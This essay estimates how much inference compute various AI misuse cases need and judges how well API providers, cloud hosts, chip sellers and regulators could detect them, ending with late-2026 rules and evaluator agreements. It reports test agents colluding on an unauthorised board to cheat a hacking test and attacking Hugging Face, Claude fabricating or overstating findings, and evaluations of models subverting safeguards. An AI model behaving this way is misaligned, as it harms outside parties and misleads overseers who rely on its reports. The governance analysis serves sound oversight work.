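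Anthropic published no token total, but two rough guesses are possible. If attacking each of the 30 organisations took as many tokens as one full attempt at AISI's simulation, the campaign used 3 billion tokens. If the group sent five requests a second, of 50,000 tokens each, for ten days without a break, it used 216 billion. The second guess is probably much too high because it treats the peak rate as constant, but even that many tokens would need only 250 chips for the ten days.

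The need for human review may have limited that campaign more than inference did. The operators had to approve each major step, and someone had to check Claude's findings because it often overstated them or made up results. In one example Anthropic gives, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows how large a group of agents can become, although no person was misusing them. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the incident with METR.

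An upper estimate assumes that all 1,200 agents wrote continuously for the week at 78 tokens a second, the average speed that CAICT measured for Chinese services. That comes to 57 billion tokens, which would have kept about 110 chips busy on the middle assumptions for Google. Agents also reread their history at each step, which took more compute than the writing in the earlier example, so the total would be about 520 chips for the week. Actual use was probably lower, because agents spend time waiting for programs to finish.

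### Persuasion and fraud

A chatbot can change somebody's mind in a short conversation. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured one presidential candidate. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris.

A six-minute conversation might involve 2,000 written tokens, but about 10,000 tokens in total because the history is sent again at each turn. That would cost about one cent at average prices. Conversations like this with 100 million people would take 1 trillion tokens, or 278,000 chip-hours, and cost about $1 million. The tokens would be about 5% of what OpenAI's API processed in a day in March 2026, and the chip-hours would be 0.07% of what the 16-million-chip fleet provides in a day.

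Persuading people costs far more than that, because most of the money goes on getting their attention. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a study that put the cost of persuading one voter with a chatbot at $48–75, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. If a campaign needed 100 one-cent conversations to persuade one voter, inference would account for $1 of that $48–75. Traditional methods also reach large numbers of people more easily, so a campaign with unlimited free inference might still not reach many voters.

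These figures come from experiments, not covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) finds that the people behind such operations usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and rarely keep to one platform. Token prices don't include the cost of those accounts and websites, or of the staff who run them.

Fraud may take more tokens per person because the deception can last for weeks. A scheme that exchanged 200,000 tokens with each of a million people would use 200 billion tokens, costing about $200,000 at average prices. If one person in a thousand lost $1,000, the scheme would take in $1 million. Fraudsters can therefore afford a lot of inference, and token volume is a better warning sign here than in the biology trial.

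### Misuse and the world's chips

The table shows how many chips would have to run for a full day in each case. Every row except Hugging Face, which includes rereading, assumes 1,000 tokens a second per chip, so those numbers could be ten times higher or lower.

| Case | Tokens | Chips for one day | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest AI user in the biology trial | 1.4 million | 0.02 | Measured tokens |
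| One full attempt at AISI's network simulation | 100 million | 1 | Budget set by AISI |
| One success at it by the first Mythos Preview | up to 330 million | 4 | Budget and success rate |
| Espionage campaign, low guess | 3 billion | 35 | Counts of organisations, assumed tokens |
| Espionage campaign, high guess | 216 billion | 2,500 | Peak request rate, assumed tokens |
| 1,200 agents writing nonstop for a week | 57 billion written | 3,600 | Count of agents, assumed speed |
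| Six-minute chats with 100 million people | 1 trillion | 11,600 | Length of chat, assumed tokens |

Even the last row would take less than a thousandth of the 16 million chips operating at the end of 2025, and the number of chips had probably almost doubled by September 2026. The uses in the table that need the most inference are also not the most dangerous. A campaign that chats with 100 million people uses about 700,000 times as much inference as the heaviest user in the biology trial, but advice that helped one person make a pathogen could kill far more people than the campaign would.

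The documented cases probably overstate typical volumes, because an operation that sends several requests a second is easier to notice than one that sends a few questions a day. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in fields including hacking, fraud, influence campaigns and biology, so it leaves out any that the company did not find.

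Those operations didn't need the strongest models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that they involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one, a case of distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), used the more capable Fable or Mythos classes. This may be partly because Anthropic has sold Mythos only to selected customers and Fable was on sale for only part of the period.

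### Whether the gravest uses would need a fleet

These volumes all come from tests or from harms well short of a catastrophe, so the worst misuse might need thousands of agents working for months. If it does, the inference would be much easier to notice, and few people could afford it.

One argument for this comes from competition between attackers and defenders. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, describes the writer Drew Breunig's reading of AISI's results. If a model keeps finding flaws as long as somebody pays for tokens, defenders have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. Organisations that own important systems would then already have spent very large sums searching them for flaws, and a small attacker would find few left.

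Test results support the premise that models achieve more with larger token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that larger budgets substantially improved results in several fields, including hacking. Newer models gained more from them. AISI reports that when it raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14.

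The number of tokens needed for those gains grows quickly, because AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, a 60% success rate would take about 2.4 billion tokens and 90% would take about 110 billion, more than 2,000 times as many as 30%. Even 110 billion tokens would cost only about $63,000 at $2 per chip-hour, which many criminal groups could afford.

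A project on the scale of a state weapons programme would need more inference. Suppose it needs 100 specialists working for two years, or 400,000 hours, and all the work can be done on computers. At a billion tokens per working week, the project would take 10 trillion tokens. Ten attempts would take 100 trillion, or 28 million chip-hours. That is about 3,200 chips running for a year, or 0.02% of the world's fleet, at a cost of $56 million. A government or a large criminal organisation could pay for that, but an individual could not.

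A deadline changes this more than the size of the task does. An attacker who needed the same 100 trillion tokens within a week, perhaps to strike many organisations before they could react, would need about 165,000 chips, or 1% of the fleet. Only the largest developers and cloud companies have that much capacity in one place, and they would probably notice a customer using it.

More inference also may not help much with some of the worst harms. AISI found that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. They help little when feedback is weak or slow, and on a benchmark of medical questions every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Laboratory work gives slow feedback, and running more agents doesn't make cells grow faster. AISI also found that newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens, although they did worse than their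 predecessors on 10–30% of tasks.

The Hugging Face incident shows that 700 agents can join one attack, but not how many the attack needed. Researchers could test whether the number of agents matters by giving the same total number of tokens to one agent, to ten and to a thousand, and comparing how often each group succeeds. If only the thousand succeeded, an attacker with eight chips could not make up for running fewer agents by taking longer.

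Tests against defended systems would provide the most direct evidence for large fleets. The case for large fleets would be much stronger if models failed with 100 million tokens but succeeded with 100 billion, and the cost per success was still falling at the highest budgets. In AISI's current tests on difficult tasks, the cost per success falls at first, then rises as more tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI says it plans simulations with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which may provide some of this evidence soon.

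Developers could add to this evidence without running any tests. When Anthropic or OpenAI bans the accounts behind an operation, it can count the tokens those accounts used, at least on its own service. If the companies published those totals alongside the number of organisations or people affected, analysts could replace the 70-fold range for the espionage campaign with a single figure.

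## Judging how much high-stakes inference a few companies could oversee

Most of the misuse cases with a measured or estimated token count would need from a fraction of one chip to a few hundred chips. A regulator can't find operations that small by watching the world's compute, so it has to rely on a company that handles the inference to notice them. Those companies differ widely in what they can see.

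### What each layer can see

An API provider has the readable text of every request and reply, along with the customer's account and payment details and the time of each request. It can refuse a single request or close an account. It doesn't see what customers do with the answers or who uses a reseller's account.

A cloud host that only rents out machines sees much less. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed using cloud companies as intermediaries for regulators and examined what these companies already know. At a minimum, they have billing information and basic technical data about how customers use the hardware. With these, a host can probably work out who the customer is, roughly how many operations it has used, and whether it is running large-scale training or inference. Without seeing the customer's code or data, the host can't check finer details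 or block one particular model, though it can close the account.

| Layer | What it sees | What it doesn't see | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| API provider | Requests, replies, accounts, payments | The customer's activity elsewhere; people behind a reseller | One request or one account |
| Cloud host | Customer, number and type of chips, hours, usage patterns | Requests, replies, which model is running | An account and its machines |
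| Chip seller | Buyer, number of chips, stated destination | Who uses the chips later, and for what | Future sales |
| Power company | The site's total draw over time | Everything inside the building | Power to the whole site |

Chip sellers and power suppliers have the widest reach but see the least of the inference being run. Every AI chip in a data centre depends on both, including chips on a company's own premises, which API providers and cloud hosts don't see.

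### Why totals miss small misuse and can expose a large fleet

Eight H100s, enough to run the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, draw about 12 kilowatts with their share of the server and other equipment, which is about 0.01% of the power used by a data centre drawing 100 megawatts. If ordinary demand changes the site's draw by 5% between morning and afternoon, that change is more than 400 times what the eight chips use, so they are hard to detect from the site's total power use. The chip seller would also have trouble picking them out, because an order for eight chips looks like thousands of others.

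Totals are useful when a fleet is large and nobody can explain it. The 165,000 chips an attacker would need to process 100 trillion tokens within a week would draw around 240 megawatts if they were H100s. Somebody would have to buy them, house them and connect them to the grid. Totals can also expose a smaller fleet when they don't match. Suppose a company has bought 20,000 H100s and tells a regulator that it rents 5,000 to named customers and keeps 15,000 in storage. The rented chips would draw about 7 megawatts. If the meter shows 29, the chips reported as stored are running too.

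This comparison works for one company or site but not for the whole world. The estimate of smuggled chips alone is uncertain by more than a million H100e, so a missing fleet of 165,000 would be too small to detect. Site-level figures may get easier to obtain in some places. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

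A power meter might also show what kind of work a site does. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the load behind one meter as a dominant training run plus a background of smaller training jobs, then compares this with the same data centre when inference replaces the dominant run. Inference gets the same share of peak power but draws less on average, which is one of the differences a detector could use. The method is designed to detect the dominant training run and treats inference as the case without one.

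### Telling training from inference

Several research groups have tried to identify what kind of work an individual chip is doing. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of one Nvidia H200 with an external probe, because an operator can fake a chip's own readings. He took 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI programs. A classifier then separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip was updating the model's parameters.

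An accuracy of 97% still produces many false alarms. If an inspector recorded each of 10,000 chips once while all of them were running inference, and the classifier misread 3% of the recordings, about 300 chips would look suspicious. Longer or repeated recordings would probably reduce that number. The 97% figure is also for operators who aren't hiding anything. Gargiulo made another 680 recordings to test four ways of disguising training as inference.

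*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses the chip's own readings and focuses more on disguised workloads. Of its 93 training workloads, 59 imitate inference or non-AI work, and it trains its classifier on more than 1,400 labelled records. Another method, WAVE, identifies inference with 87–93% accuracy, but its overhead of 1,200–5,300% is more than any commercial host would accept for routine monitoring. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) considers the hardest setting, in which a regulator trusts neither the machine's owner nor the chip, and finds that timing shifts and memory delays can reveal patterns in how a chip is used.

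This research is mainly useful for proposals that would restrict large training runs and leave inference alone. Nearly all inference is harmless, so the label "inference" helps a host detect misuse only when it contradicts what the customer said. If a customer claims to be training weather models but its 5,000 chips show the pattern of a language model serving requests, the host has a reason to ask questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become less distinct, which could make such contradictions harder to detect. It also finds that researchers have not yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference compute.

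### A coverage test

How much misuse a layer could catch depends on two numbers:

coverage = share of the relevant inference that passes the layer × chance that the layer notices

Relevant inference is inference used by people planning harm, who may run their own models more often than other users do. The company has to notice such use early enough to act.

The chance of noticing rises with the length of the operation. If each conversation or agent session gives the provider a chance c of noticing, the chance over k sessions is:

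chance of noticing = 1 − (1 − c)^k

If c is 1%, a provider would notice 18% of people who needed 20 conversations and 63% of operations that ran 100 agent sessions. The formula overstates detection because it treats sessions as independent, while a filter that misses one request will probably miss similar ones.

Companies don't publish how much misuse they miss, so the next table uses assumptions, with plausible ranges in brackets. The table covers API providers as a group. Its last two columns show how much coverage changes when one input varies across its full range and the other stays at its middle value.

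| Misuse | Share passing API providers | Chance of noticing | Coverage | Varying only the share | Varying only the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to one person | 70% (50–90%) | 20% (5–50%) | 14% | 10–18% | 4–35% |
| Long operation by agents | 60% (30–90%) | 60% (40–80%) | 36% | 18–54% | 24–48% |
| Mass persuasion | 40% (15–80%) | 50% (30–70%) | 20% | 8–40% | 12–28% |

For advice, oversight depends mostly on the chance that a company notices the request. Someone without technical skills will probably use a familiar service, so the share of these requests that a few companies handle is fairly high. But the requests are few and can resemble a student's questions.

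The share matters somewhat more for long operations, because an operation that sends several requests a second gives a provider plenty to notice. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign this way. But the people running such an operation tend to have the skills to host a model themselves, and open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by only a few months.

Overseeing persuasion depends even more on the companies' share of inference, because small, cheap models can hold a political conversation, so a campaign can run in many places. A provider that handled a whole campaign would almost certainly flag some of its conversations, but it couldn't tell from one flagged conversation about an election that thousands of accounts belong to the same campaign.

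Limiting oversight to a few companies lowers the share further. Suppose three developers handle 80% of the long operations that go through API providers, in line with their part of spending outside China. The share then drops from 60% to 48%, and coverage from 36% to 29%. For persuasion, the three might handle only half, which would cut coverage from 20% to 10%. On these assumptions, a few companies would catch less than half of each kind of misuse in the table, though they could still stop many operations.

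Cloud hosts add little to those numbers. If another 25% of long operations run on rented machines, and the host has a 2% chance of noticing them from usage patterns, coverage rises by half a percentage point. For the attacker who needs 165,000 chips within a week, the same formula would give coverage of about 86%, since perhaps 95% of such operations would have to use a large host or developer, and a 90% chance of noticing seems reasonable.

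Regulators could replace some of these assumptions with measurements. They could pay testers to run 100 harmless imitations of an operation through a provider and count how many it flags. If it flagged 20, the true rate would probably lie between 13% and 29%, which is much narrower than the range assumed for advice. The share is harder to measure, since regulators can't count the operations that avoid every provider.

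### Customer checks and clouds as intermediaries

The best-known proposal for cloud hosts is modeled on banking's "know your customer" rules, which require banks to verify who their clients are. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require the same of companies that rent out AI compute. Before a customer could use more than a set amount of compute, the host would verify the company, its directors and the people who control it, ask what the compute was for, and check the customer against government lists. The host would then watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose and report high-risk customers. Hosts bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate a customer's total number of operations from its bill.

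Egan and Heim designed the scheme for the development of frontier models and left inference out of its scope. It would be a poor tool against misuse because only one of the cases estimated earlier would cross its threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the compute used to train models like GPT-4, which is in the same range as the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. At an H100's peak speed, 10^25 operations take about 1.4 million chip-hours, or $2.8 million at $2 an hour. The high guess for the espionage campaign is 60,000 chip-hours, or 4% of the threshold, and six-minute chats with 100 million people would use 20%. The imagined project on the scale of a state weapons programme, with ten attempts, would exceed the threshold by a factor of 20.

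To catch the espionage campaign, the threshold would have to drop to about $120,000 of compute. The checks would be costly at that level, but they look feasible because relatively few customers spend that much. The low guess for the campaign's compute is only about $1,700, and a threshold there would cover a huge number of ordinary businesses. Egan and Heim accept that some dangerous models need little compute and would leave those to other safeguards.

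Heim and colleagues proposed a wider role for hosts, which would secure AI systems against theft, keep records, verify what customers report, and cut off customers that break the rules. They note that governments already use companies this way, since airlines verify passengers and banks report suspicious transfers. Two of these tasks could matter for misuse. Security protects the parameters of closed models, and a stolen copy would let a thief run a frontier model with no provider watching. If investigators trace an attack to a rented machine, the host can use its records to identify who rented it, provided it checked the customer's identity at the start.

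Rules like these work only if governments enforce them. Egan and Heim recount that US banks largely ignored a duty to report large cash transactions from 1972 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reporting then rose sharply, but customers also tried much more often to avoid it.

### Objections and replies

Privacy is the most immediate objection. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs no access to code or data, because the host can see from the order how many chips the customer wants and how to connect them. This is a good answer for hosts, but without that access they can't recognise misuse. Some clouds sell "confidential" computing, designed so that the host can't see the customer's data. Heim and colleagues hope that a later version could let customers prove specific facts about their work and keep the rest secret.

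API providers already receive the text, so the privacy objection to their screening depends on how many innocent people it would expose. Suppose 100 of ChatGPT's billion weekly users are planning serious harm. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand would produce 90 correct flags and about a million false ones. If a second, independent check had the same error rates, 81 of the dangerous users and about 1,000 innocent ones would remain flagged, few enough for people to review. Whether this answers the privacy objection depends on how independent the checks are and on what happens to the records of the million people the second check clears.

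Customer checks could also give a few large firms more power over their rivals. An oversight role would give Amazon, Google and Microsoft a reason to study how Anthropic, a competitor, uses their machines and a pretext to restrict that use. Heim and colleagues expect only a limited effect on competition, because the rules would apply only to large hosts and to customers with workloads worth tens of millions of dollars or more. Those thresholds do more to protect small companies than to protect Anthropic, which is among the largest customers. Their proposal also separates verification from enforcement, which is a better safeguard. A host could report the facts and let a government body decide whether to refuse service, with a right of appeal.

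Compliance costs could also drive out smaller hosts. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Exempting small companies would avoid the cost but leave a gap in oversight, and small API providers can grow quickly.

Stricter monitoring may push people planning harm towards open-weight models or foreign hosts. The coverage formula shows how much displacement would cancel the gain from a measure. If better screening doubles the chance of noticing dangerous advice from 20% to 40%, coverage rises as long as more than 35% of those users stay with API providers, which is half of the original 70%. For long operations, raising the chance from 60% to 80% increases coverage only if the share stays above 45%. Screening for dangerous advice therefore has more room to improve before displacement cancels the gain.

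Displacement also makes things harder for users, who lose the newest abilities and have to find hardware, software and some expertise. This argument is weak for harms that last year's open-weight models can already support. On foreign hosts, Heim and colleagues argue that several countries need to adopt the scheme, or the activity will move to places with less oversight. US rules would reach American companies' sites abroad, but not those of Chinese companies.

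Customers may also split their compute between accounts or companies to stay under a threshold, as bank customers once split cash deposits to stay under $10,000. Egan and Heim want hosts to share information so they can spot this, but note that US antitrust law may limit how much competitors can share.

Internal use is the hardest case, because when a developer's staff or agents run an unreleased model, only the developer sees the requests. A host such as Amazon knows how many chips Anthropic is using but not why. Heim and colleagues want in-house compute to follow the same rules as rented compute, so that a company can't avoid the rules by calling its use internal. But a company such as Google, which owns the chips and trains the models, would then be checking itself. An independent check would require an outsider with access to the developer's records.

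### Law and commitments in late 2026

US customer checks for cloud compute began with a 2023 executive order, since revoked, that told cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The remote-access rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, is now the closest thing in force to Egan and Heim's scheme. It took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

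Under the rule, a data centre's suppliers need a licence if customers from China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries have access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s there. The limit appears to apply to all these customers combined, so ten Chinese companies each renting 100 H100s at one site would exceed it. Sites that share workloads as one system count as a single data centre, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

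The rule also means that chip sellers must now ask about the customers who will rent the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote access used to train or supply models for restricted companies. It can therefore apply to inference sold through an intermediary.

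Even so, the rule controls who rents compute, not how they use it, although it exempts chips running only a commercial recommender system if the exporter reports the arrangement. A customer from an unrestricted country could rent 100,000 chips without triggering the rule. The limit is also high compared with what misuse would require. At 1,000 tokens a second each, 760 H100s could run the six-minute chats with 100 million people in about 15 days.

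The rule may not survive a court challenge. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority to change that without a new law. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS that authority, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, and it will lapse if the current Congress ends in January without a vote.

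Chip sellers have started to act on their own. Nvidia has indicated that it won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, which cites CNBC reporting. The 50% threshold matches BIS's reading of an older rule, which already requires a licence when a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's compute.

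The EU's AI Act regulates developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through an API or its source code, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could help the Commission find out how well a developer's monitoring works, which would improve the least certain input for advice. They give it much less control over an open-weight model after its release, and this part of the Act puts no duties on companies that only rent out chips.

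In late September, executives of the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia also signed a voluntary White House accord. The accord commits the companies to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which host much of the signatories' inference, are not on NPR's list.

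Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by agreeing to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, and promised it access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

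The companies also negotiated over what evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies sought strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish. Anthropic kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports and only redacts confidential information.

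On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use, the part of inference that no host or customer can see. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. That amounts to an outside estimate of how likely OpenAI is to notice misbehaviour by its models, but it doesn't cover misuse by people. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can report that OpenAI declined.

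*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) praises the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman pledged in September. The arrangement is also small, since Apollo will have a team of six for four months.
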